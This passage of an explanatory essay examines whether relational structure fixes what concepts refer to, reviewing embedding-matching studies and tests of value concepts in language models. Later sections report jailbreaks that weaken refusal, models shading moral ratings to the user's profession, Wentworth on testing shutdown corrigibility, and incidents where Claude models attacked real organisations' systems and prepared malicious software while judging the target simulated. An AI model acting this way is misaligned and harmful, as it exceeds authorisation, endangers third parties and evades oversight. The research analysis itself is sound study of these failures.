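| group 2 | group 1 | group 3 | 0.41 |
| group 1 | group 2 | group 3 | 0.53 |

The best pairing takes group 3 to be the birds, which resemble dogs in being animals and aeroplanes in having wings.

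Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, state the general problem. Let X_ij be the similarity of items i and j in one system, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other. A pairing π assigns each item i a partner π(i). With squared differences, the search looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j=1}^{N} \left(X_{ij} - Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2.$$

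This sum counts each pair of items twice, which doesn't affect which pairing wins.

If the sum is zero, π is an isomorphism. Tables from real models never agree exactly, so the search finds the pairing that comes closest to an isomorphism. Internal symmetries are again a problem. For example, if birds and dogs were equally similar to aeroplanes in both tables, we could swap them without increasing the mismatch.

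Like counts of words that occur together, similarities have no direction, so a table of them can be rigid only because its numbers differ.

The search is also hard, and no known method is efficient in every case. Ten items allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, but 20 items allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

### Larger systems are easier to match

In an early demonstration from psychology, *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked how children could learn names that nobody has explicitly taught them. They built three systems of concepts with the same algorithm, which learns vectors from how often things occur together. The first system used words from web pages. The second used about nine million photographs in which people or programs had marked the objects, so that two concepts were related if they appeared in the same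 picture. The third used about two million sound clips that people had labelled.

Roads and Love measured the structural fit of a matching between two systems' concepts by how closely the systems' rankings of concept pairs by similarity agreed under that matching. They then took up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones also had a better fit. For text and images, the correlation between fit and accuracy rose steeply with the number of concepts.

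| Number of concepts | Correlation between structural fit and correct pairing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 is the correlation between how well a pairing fit and how many of its pairs were correct, not a success rate. Roads and Love sampled pairings whose accuracy they already knew and left the search for the best one to future work.

In systems with few concepts, many wrong pairings fit better than the correct one. Roads and Love scored this from 0, when every wrong pairing fits better, to 1, when none does. With ten concepts, text and images scored 0.50 on average, and adding sound as a third system raised the score to 0.61. With 59 concepts, adding sound raised the score only from 0.945 to 0.954. Sets of words that children learn early also scored higher than random sets, with 0.65 compared to 0.53 for the smallest sets.

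These results support the claim that a richer network has fewer internal symmetries. In a system of ten concepts, several may have nearly the same relations to the rest, so swapping them barely changes the structure. Adding more concepts gives each concept more relations that distinguish it from the others.

Even in a large system, some swaps barely reduce the fit. Roads and Love started from the correct pairing and swapped two concepts at a time, choosing from birds, fruits and musical instruments. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, reduced the fit by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for two from different groups, such as pear and violin. Blind matching is therefore more likely to confuse similar concepts than unrelated ones.

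This is reassuring for concepts about fruit, but less so for value concepts. People write about harm and benefit in many of the same contexts, such as discussions of a medicine, so a model may give the two words similar vectors. Swapping them might then reduce the fit only slightly, even though it would reverse the advice.

The study also relied on annotated data. Someone who marks the dogs in a set of photographs has already decided which parts of the pictures show the same kind of thing, so the matching only has to find the name for that kind. Roads and Love also tried vectors that a network trained without labels had computed from pixels. These still aligned fairly well with text, but the pictures came from a collection that people had already sorted by concept.

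### Matching words with photographs

Schnaus and colleagues then searched for the best pairing. They tested 27 language models and more than 30 vision models on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have the same ten classes, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each class, they separately averaged the vectors of its photographs and the vectors of several phrases that named it. With ten classes, they could check every possible pairing.

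Random pairing gets 10% of the classes right on average, and most combinations of models did better. The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. It reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10 with another. The vision model's training method mattered more than its size.

A pairing that fits fairly well can still be mostly wrong. In a comparison of search methods on ten classes, random pairings had an average mismatch of 1.81. A fast approximate method reduced this to 0.55, but only 38% of its pairs were correct. The pairing with the lowest possible mismatch, 0.32, was entirely correct.

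The researchers had used human labels to group the photographs before averaging each class, though not to name the classes. In a further test without this help, an algorithm sorted the photographs into ten groups by their vectors alone, and the search then matched the groups with the ten names. The resulting classifier labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly with the best combination of models, and between 27% and 45% with most of the others. These results are well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the system had never seen a picture with a name attached. But the drop from the earlier results suggests that sorting things into the right kinds is a large part of the problem.

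Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets, taken from two collections of 100 classes each. They matched some sets of up to about 40 classes accurately, but they had chosen these sets by looking for classes whose similarities agreed well under the true pairing. The result shows that some sizeable sets of concepts have matching structures in text and images, but someone without the true pairing could not have found those sets this way. Accuracy fell as the sets grew. CLIP, which did best on most of the larger sets, was trained on images together with their captions, so its vectors already reflected which words go with which pictures.

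This decline does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger systems are easier to match. Roads and Love measured how well fit correlates with accuracy across sampled pairings, whereas Schnaus and colleagues had to find the best pairing, which becomes much harder as the number of items grows. Their larger sets also contained finer distinctions, and some classes had different relations in text and in images, while additional concepts help only if the two systems relate them in similar ways.

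Schnaus and colleagues doubt that blind matching would work for abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which may appear in text but not in images. They also warn that symmetries can make several pairings equally good.

### Colour words

Colours allow a more direct comparison with perception, because psychologists have measured how different colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) placed 18 common English colour words in a colour space where distance corresponds to visible difference, based on how 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They then compared distances in this space with similarities among the vectors that text-trained language models gave the same words.

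The two tables were modestly correlated. When every colour word was placed in the same set of simple sentences, BERT's best rank correlation was 0.24. This roughly means that, for any two pairs of colours, the pair that is more alike in BERT's vectors is also more alike to human vision about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. Simpler word vectors showed a similar correlation, and larger versions of BERT matched perception better than smaller ones.

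The agreement also depended on how people use the words. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", fitted perception less well, because in these phrases they don't describe how something looks. Words that describe many different things fitted better. This could matter for value terms too, since "harm" occurs in fixed phrases such as "no harm done" as well as in descriptions of injuries.

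Abdou and colleagues knew which word went with which colour, so they measured how well the correct pairing fits. They did not test whether a search would find it, and with a correlation this modest, wrong pairings might fit better. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) describes matching colour similarities from people with those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without using the correct pairing.

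### Translating between systems learned from text

Matching two systems that both come from text is much easier. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews methods that align word vectors from two languages without a dictionary. For pairs such as English and Italian, these methods translated as well as methods trained on known translations, and sometimes better.

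In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to vectors for whole passages. Each program that produces such vectors has its own coordinates, so one program's vectors are useless to another. The researchers trained a translator, vec2vec, on two sets of a million passages, one for each program, with no passage in both.

Vec2vec is trained to meet three requirements. Translated vectors must be hard for a separate network to distinguish from genuine ones. Translating a vector into the other system and back must return nearly the original. Translation must also preserve the similarities among a batch of vectors. For one pair of programs, vec2vec chose the correct vector from 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. When Jha and colleagues removed the requirement about similarities, its success rate fell to about zero.

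Across 20 combinations of text programs, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. For the pair that reached 91%, 50,000 passages from one of the programs worked almost as well as a million, but with 10,000 the success rate was only about 1%. The translators had learned from Wikipedia and questions about it, but they also worked well on tweets, succeeding at least 80% of the time for 19 of the 20 combinations. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the programs. Translation to and from CLIP, whose training had also included images, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time.

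Using only the translated vectors, Jha and colleagues also extracted information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails for some pairs of programs. They could do this because they had full access to the program they translated into, and could give it any text and see which vector came out. The translator learned from structure which vectors corresponded, and access to the program connected those vectors with known texts.

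Text can be about justice and consent as easily as dogs, so these methods aren't limited to things that cameras can record. But they only connect one system learned from text with another. If the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment learned to translate English signals into Italian ones, it still wouldn't know which fruit is a coconut. Matching text with photographs connects words with visible things, but it has worked mostly for concrete nouns.

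### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that systems with very different training have similar structures because large neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that larger vision and language models measure the distances between items in more similar ways. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Text and images are like different shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either might recover that world's structure.

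Ramidi and Scharp set out the idealised argument behind the hypothesis. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and that text and images each record every event, using one distinct record for each kind of event. In each medium, two records then occur together exactly as often as the two kinds of event do. Training can make the dot products of vectors reflect these frequencies, as in the word vectors that Karkada and colleagues studied. Models of text and models of images should therefore learn the same vectors, apart from a rotation.

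Real text doesn't meet this condition. A photograph has many correct descriptions, a description can fit many photographs, and much writing doesn't record events at all. Ramidi and Scharp also point out that the vector for "dragon" has nearly the same position relative to other English words as its counterpart has in Portuguese, close to the words for serpents and monsters. Pictures of dragons fit this pattern too, although dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp accept that different systems share a structure, but deny that this shows it is the structure of reality.

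### Limits on the shared structure

Several papers from 2026 found that models share less structure than the hypothesis suggests. They compared models on captioned images, where the correct pairing was already known, so they tested only how well that pairing fits.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examined a measure that Huh and colleagues had applied to 1,024 captioned images. For each captioned image, the measure takes the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counts how many items appear in both lists. In a collection that small, both models' closest match to a picture of a car may simply be another car. In a large collection, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

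Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models shared an average of 13.5% of their neighbours with 1,024 items and 0.8% with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language was stable only when the neighbour lists grew with the collection and always included its closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

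*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that measured agreement depends on the test data as well as the models. Koepke and colleagues also ranked language models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that agreement with vision had levelled off among recent models.

Some of the reported convergence may come from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that models with longer vectors can score higher on common measures even if their vectors are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions many times to estimate how high scores could be by chance, then corrected the reported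 scores accordingly.

After this correction, the correlation between a measure of overall geometry and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are close to one another. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so even this agreement concerns broad categories.

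*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing shared neighbours with overall geometry mixes up two differences, one between local and global structure and the other between which items are related and how far apart they are. To separate them, the paper constructs a global measure that ignores distance. It joins all the items of a system into one network with the shortest possible total length of line, then counts the lines that two systems share. In all 204 pairs tested, vision and language models shared more lines than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more. The agreement therefore extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

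You and colleagues then weighted each shared line by how closely its length matched in the two systems. A line that is 10% longer in one system than in the other gets a weight of about 0.91 under the most tolerant setting, about 0.39 under the next, and almost zero under the third. Average agreement fell to 83%, 35% and 6% of its original level under these settings, and it fell almost as fast for local neighbours. Some decline is inevitable because each stricter setting gives less weight to lines whose lengths differ. But capable models also lost most of their advantage over weaker ones as the settings became stricter, which suggests that models are not converging on exact distances. You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues, so it remains open whether the shared lines would survive in a much larger collection.

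These limits make blind matching harder. The formula compares exact similarities, which seem to be the part of the structure that models share least. Comparing only the order of similarities, as Roads and Love did, should reduce this problem. Agreement on broad categories may be enough to match "dog" and "ship" with the right photographs, but value concepts often depend on fine distinctions. For example, a search that distinguishes consent from injury might still mismatch consent with reluctant compliance.

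### Where the second system comes from

When a search correctly matches "dog" with a group of photographs, the photographs are already connected with dogs, because somebody pointed a camera at dogs to take them. The search uses similarities to select the group that goes with the word, without being given the correct pairs, which is a real achievement for structure. But the experiments don't test whether relations could determine reference if the items in both systems had no connection with the world.

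The researchers also decided which two systems to match. The search returns a best pairing for any two tables of the same size, even if they concern different subjects. If we turned the six-term value network and the airport network into tables by the same rule, their mismatch would be zero, and the search would pair "harm" with fog. Jha and colleagues made a similar choice when they assumed that the unknown vectors came from English text.

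*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Platonic representation hypothesis, arguing that without a criterion for what fixes the content of a model's states, a chance correlation could pass for genuine representation. A close fit between two large, detailed systems is some evidence that they concern the same things, because such a fit is unlikely to arise by chance. But Roads and Love, like Schnaus and colleagues, compared different ways of pairing the items in two systems that they already knew concerned the same things. Neither team tested whether the words would fit a system about some other subject nearly as well.

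Free reinterpretation doesn't affect these experiments, because the photographs stay connected to dogs and ships throughout. Someone could still reinterpret "photograph" and "dog" along with everything else, as Putnam did, but the search doesn't have to rule this out.

For value concepts, the main difficulty is finding a suitable second system. A photograph of a patient signing a form may look the same whether the patient was willing or under threat, so similarities among photographs could easily match "consent" with signing. Video and sound would record some threats, but not one made a week earlier. Another option is a collection of cases that people have compared, for example by judging which acts do similar amounts of harm. A search could then match a model's value terms with these cases without any known pairs, though a few known pairs would make the search easier. The people who judged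 the cases would supply the link between the cases and harm.

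## Tests of value concepts in language models

Asking whether relations among concepts can fix reference assumes that models learn the relations among human concepts. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that they do. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that "fairness" signifies and everything that signifies it, so a model trained on human writing grasps the concept before anyone trains it to behave well. They add that if such a model marks helping a friend to spread fake news as unproblematic, we might read the answer as part of a real system of moral meaning instead of a mistake. That makes the claim hard to test, since almost any answer could then show a grasp of some morality. Comparing models with people can at least show whether the models have learned human morality.

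Even a clear mistake can have several causes. Suppose a model schedules an operation for a woman who signed the consent form under threat, and a tester then tells it about the threat. If the model still says she consented, its concept of consent may be a concept of signing, so the term has the wrong referent. If it says she did not consent and cancels the operation, the mistake came from a false belief. If it says she did not consent but goes ahead anyway, the fault is a weak motive. To tell these causes apart, a tester has to vary what the model knows and record both what it says and what it does.

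### Moral, grammatical and economic good

People can call a deed, a sentence or a watch good without confusing moral, grammatical and economic value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models also distinguish these kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences about deeds ranging from very bad to very good, such as selling fake cancer medicine or donating a kidney to a stranger. They then made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. A second set of 68 sentences was grammatically correct, but each mentioned an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, worth $25 in one version and $7,500 in another.

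One group of 67 people rated the first set for morality, and another 67 rated it for grammar. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The table shows how closely some models' ratings of grammar and economic value followed the right standard and human ratings of the deed.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and shop prices | Economic ratings and human moral ratings |
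|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water projects at 9.29. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but the models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. The correlations between the models' moral ratings and people's were between 0.91 and 0.99.

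The grammar result is better supported than the economic one. Cho and colleagues compared the models' economic ratings with shop prices, not human estimates, so we don't know whether people's estimates would also have depended on the deed. The models also had to rate whole sentences for economic value, so some may have priced the kidney instead of the watch.

Cho and colleagues averaged the models' internal states for 48 good deeds and for 48 bad deeds, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction in each model's space of internal states that roughly separates good deeds from bad ones. When they reversed each state's component along this direction, the models rated grammar and economic value more accurately. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and shop prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

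The models therefore had information that would have supported better ratings, but moral content interfered with its use. Similarly, people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, but they still know what "blue" means. The experiment shows that some models relate kinds of value in ways that people don't. It doesn't show that "grammatical" has the wrong referent, and the ratings provide no evidence about motives. False beliefs can't explain the grammar result, because a sentence's grammar can be judged from the sentence alone.

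### Consent obtained by deception

In 2020, the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers published a study of how ordinary people judge consent when someone has lied. In her scenario, a customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, saying it is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer who was lied to about the points had consented *more*. Under legal doctrine, a lie that matters more should do more to undermine consent.

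Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the study with eight models. Each model answered as 202 invented people, in separate sessions so that no answer could influence another. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Who answered | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the customer consent? | People | 3.68 | 4.72 |
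| Did the customer consent? | Models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| How much did the lie matter? | People | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much did the lie matter? | Models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Seven of the eight models gave higher consent ratings when the lie was about the points, as people did. The models may have learned this from how people talk about consent, though some may also have been trained on text about Sommers's results.

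People and models ranked the two cases in the same order but disagreed about whether the customer deceived about the points had consented. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, people leaned towards saying the customer had consented, while the models leaned strongly the other way. A method that compared only the order of the cases would miss this disagreement, which matters in practice because anyone who acts on consent has to decide how much is enough. Arbel found something similar for negligence. Models, like people, gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to what it cost, but common practice affected the models' ratings about twice as much as it affected people's.

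The story states all the relevant facts, so false beliefs probably don't explain the models' low consent ratings. The models may have a narrower concept of consent than people do, or, as Arbel speculates, later training may have made them reluctant to affirm consent in doubtful cases. A third version of the story, with an honest clerk, would help to decide between these explanations. If models gave low ratings even to an honest sale, the problem would be how they use the scale, not what they count as deception.

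### Changes of language and of user

If a model's concept of harm changed with the language of the question, it would be unclear which concept the model had. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) searched models from the LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ families for seven value concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the method.

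For each concept, they collected pairs of contrasting texts, such as a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and one on making a bomb. If r_{i+} and r_{i−} are the internal states that a model reaches at the end of the two texts in pair i, the concept's direction is the average difference over all N pairs:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i+} - r_{i-}\right).$$

They then took new pairs and checked whether the dot product with v_c was higher for the text on the positive side. Guessing would be right half the time. The smallest model's accuracy, averaged over the seven concepts, was still about 65% in Chichewa, which made up a tiny fraction of its training text. The largest BLOOMZ model tested exceeded 81% in ten of the 12 languages it was trained on.

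A single direction is too simple to be a lookup table, so it avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps. But requests about bombs differ from requests about breakfast in legality, violence and subject matter as well as harm, and a direction that sorts them correctly might respond to any of these. The test can show that a model draws a distinction close to ours in the cases tested, but not which property the distinction tracks.

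The directions also differed between languages. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, trained mostly on English, the English directions were unlike those for other languages. Directions from languages with plenty of training text often worked in languages with little, but the reverse was rare. Xu and colleagues machine-translated all the texts from English, so we can't tell from their results whether speakers of different languages mean different things by "fairness".

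Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, studied models' verdicts rather than their internal states. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-70B-Chat moral dilemmas in several languages, sometimes with an instruction about which value should take priority. GPT-4 followed the instructions most consistently, and all three models did worst in Hindi and Swahili. A model that reads Hindi poorly may misunderstand the dilemma, so the weaker results don't show that the Hindi word for a value had a different referent. People's verdicts also change with language, and tend to be more practical when the dilemma is in a foreign language.

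Verdicts can also change when all the conversations are in English. For *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) held 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user talked about their work in one of 20 professions without expressing any moral opinion, then asked how wrong one of ten acts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini's ratings for killing stayed close to 99.5. GPT's average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 36.2 points depending on the user's profession, and it sometimes rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

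The ratings tended to be lower when the user was a community organiser and higher when the user was a debt collector. The models might have applied different standards of wrongness, or favoured answers likely to please the user. They might also have interpreted "breaking the law" as different acts, such as a sit-in in one case and fraud in the other. A stranger's profession might influence people's answers too, but Fourie and colleagues did not test people in the same way. Naming a specific act, such as parking illegally outside a hospital, would remove much of the uncertainty about what the models were rating.

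### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that a model's concept of harm is distinct from its concept of what to refuse, even though developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They identified one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in the models' internal states, then pushed those states along each. Pushing along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful.

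A model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal can also differ without such intervention. Zhao and colleagues report that a model may refuse a request it internally classes as harmless. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal are separate in five families of models.

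These experiments are unusually good at distinguishing a weak motive from the other faults. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a bomb while its harmfulness signal stays high, its compliance can't be explained by a failure to classify the request as harmful. We learn less from these experiments about what the signal refers to. It might track resemblance to the kinds of request that people have labelled harmful, which might not match actual harm in a new case. For example, a model with a reliable signal for dangerous requests might have none for a dangerous dose in a routine prescription.

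The word "harmless" also appears in instructions to models, and a model's response to it may not match what people intend. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, define a phrase's *operational semantics* as how a model's behaviour changes when the phrase is in the prompt. They build a thesaurus in which two phrases are similar if they affect the model in similar ways. They found cases where these effects differed from what people would expect.

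Asking a model to edit text to fit a value word tests relations among words through the model's conduct instead of its ratings. This matters for training because developers sometimes have one model edit text to be "harmless" and then train another on the results. If an edit is unexpected, the model might have misread the text, misapplied the word or prioritized something else in the instructions.

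### Strong and weak alignment

A model can discuss a value correctly and still fail to notice when it is at stake. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, distinguish two ways of conforming to human values. A system is *weakly aligned* if it acts in line with a value without understanding it. For example, a program could protect privacy by withholding every listed kind of personal data. *Strong alignment* requires understanding the value, reasoning about people's intentions, and representing the effects of actions. They think strong alignment is needed for values such as dignity, because nobody can list in advance every way to violate someone's dignity.

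ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were tested between September 2023 and February 2024. All three did well when the question mentioned dignity, and could explain why Kant thought it wrong to use a person merely as a means. They did much worse when the value was implicit. In one story, a wealthy family goes on a picnic and finds that one of the four poles for its canopy is missing. Two servants take turns holding up the corner, and the question is how often they should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot suggested a schedule, such as swapping every 15 to 30 minutes. Gemini did so in one attempt, but in others it objected that the arrangement was unfair.

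In another story, an earthquake destroys some of the buildings on an island and leaves the rest unsanitary. All three models drafted an agreement to rent out a house that was on the island when the earthquake struck. When asked directly whether anything prevented the rental, all three acknowledged a possible problem. Their answers suggest that they could connect the damage with safety but hadn't done so unprompted, which is a failure of reasoning or attention rather than of reference. Even then, ChatGPT didn't infer that the house must be either destroyed or unsanitary.

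The canopy story is harder to interpret. Perhaps the models' concept of dignity did not cover serving as a pole, or perhaps they just answered the question asked. People could also disagree about whether the servants' dignity is at stake. Khamassi and colleagues set the standard themselves, and they acknowledge that waiters work while their customers relax. A better test would ask many people about the same story and ask the models directly whether the family was using the servants as tools.

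These tests cover the models of early 2024, and current models may not share their failures. The contrast between naming a value and noticing it is still useful for testing newer models.

Khamassi and colleagues also listed the words closest to some value terms in an OpenAI program that turns text into vectors. "Decency" and "honor" were closest to "dignity". For "fairness", the closest words after "fair" were "unfair" and "justice", with "farness" soon after, presumably because of its spelling. This supports the worry that opposites can have similar vectors, which would make them easy to confuse in blind matching. However, these words were tested without a surrounding sentence, while a model answering a question has the context to separate "fair" from "unfair".

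### Talk about shutdown

All the ratings and most of the answers so far consist of words about situations. In the post *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2023) warns against treating such words as the situations themselves. His example concerns *corrigibility*, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A user types that they need to shut the model down to adjust its goals and asks whether that is all right, and the model replies that it is.

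Nobody has tried to shut the system down, so this does not show what it would do if someone pressed a reset button or stopped the program on the server. Some people take this as evidence of corrigibility, but corrigibility depends on what the system would do in those cases. A written plan that includes "allow the shutdown" has the same limitation if nothing connects the plan to action.

Wentworth describes a better test for a system that writes plans in ordinary language and carries them out by running code. The experimenter gives the system a task, pauses it, and writes into its record of observations that the user is trying to shut it down. If the system then both plans to allow the shutdown and carries out that plan, it has shown some corrigibility. Wentworth adds that the result would apply only to that system, not to every use of the language model inside it. One could go further and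 start to shut the system down in view of its camera, so that it would also have to recognise the shutdown without being told about it.

A reader replied to Wentworth that people's words are usually good evidence about them. If a man introduces himself as John, a chemist, we believe him. This is a fair point, but we can rely on people's words because we have long experience of how they relate to people's lives. We have much less experience with models, and the connection may differ between models.

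The confusion Wentworth describes is the experimenter's mistake, not a wrong referent in the model. The statement "I will not resist shutdown" can refer to shutdown and still be false. A questionnaire therefore can't reveal a weak motive, even if the model's words refer correctly.

### Real systems that models treated as simulated

Some recent incidents provide evidence about how models act. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that required them to find a secret on a target machine. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which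 would make the fault a false belief.

In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic had since rerun the models from points in the original records, with edited evidence, to see what changed their behaviour.

One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's website and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. The table shows how often the model kept interacting with the company's system after different edits.

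| Added evidence | Share of reruns in which the model continued |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly always only to read information |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's conduct depended on information about permission, so a complete lack of motive to respect authorisation can't explain what it did. That leaves two explanations. The model may have had the ordinary concept of authorisation and wrongly believed that someone had given permission. Or its concept of "authorised" may have been closer to "not forbidden". The notice and the operator's message would stop the model in either case, because each removes permission and adds a prohibition.

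The difference appears only when nobody has granted or refused permission, as in the original incident. The six-term network doesn't settle such cases, because "forbidden" and "permitted" are opposites in it, but none of its relations determine which one applies when nobody has said anything. Consenting differs from merely not refusing in a similar way.

The model's answers to a follow-up question give some evidence that it held a false belief. When first asked, Opus 4.7 said in 75% of reruns that it was authorised. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. So the model could apply the ordinary standard, on which someone has to give permission. But the question practically stated that standard, so the evidence is inconclusive. A fairer test would be to give the model many cases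 in which nobody had mentioned permission and ask it to sort them without hinting at the standard.

Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it prepared to publish malicious software in a public library of programs. At one point, it reasoned that doing this to the real library would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the library was probably simulated. It therefore classified the act correctly when it described the act accurately, which is evidence against its terms "harm" or "authorised" having the wrong referent.

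A simple false belief doesn't explain the model's behavior well either. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, presented just before the model committed to the plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took the harmful course in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. It abandoned that course only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

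The model could say that a target might be real while thinking it very unlikely, so it may have held a false belief throughout. But someone who cared enough about not harming strangers would stop to check even if the risk were small. Anthropic therefore describes two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. In one follow-up, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 2% or less when asked why it was continuing.

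If a model's aims can shape its beliefs in this way, a weak motive may cause a false belief. Correcting the belief in one case would then not prevent the next mistake. Anthropic has tried to reproduce the behaviour in safe simulations, where newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

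## What further grounding would fix the referents

An anchor ties a term to its referent without relying on other terms. A learner may not need one for every term, since knowing what "harm" refers to can help identify the referents of related terms. How much this helps depends on whether the relations keep their meanings.

### Counting anchors

Without "refusal overrides benefit", the six-term network has four symmetries. If a reader learns from another source what "harm" refers to, that also settles the other five terms, because the only symmetry that keeps harm in place is the one that moves nothing. Learning what "forbidden" refers to doesn't settle all the others, even if the reader also learns what "permitted" refers to. The sideways swap is still possible, because it exchanges harm with refusal and benefit with consent but leaves "forbidden" and "permitted" in place.

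This assumes that "counts towards" and "opposite" keep their usual meanings. If we can reinterpret these relations along with the terms, each anchor fixes the referent of only its own term. Two anchors then leave four terms and four candidate referents, which we can pair in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

| Anchored terms | Possibilities if the relations keep their meanings | Possibilities if the relations may change |
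|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 720 |
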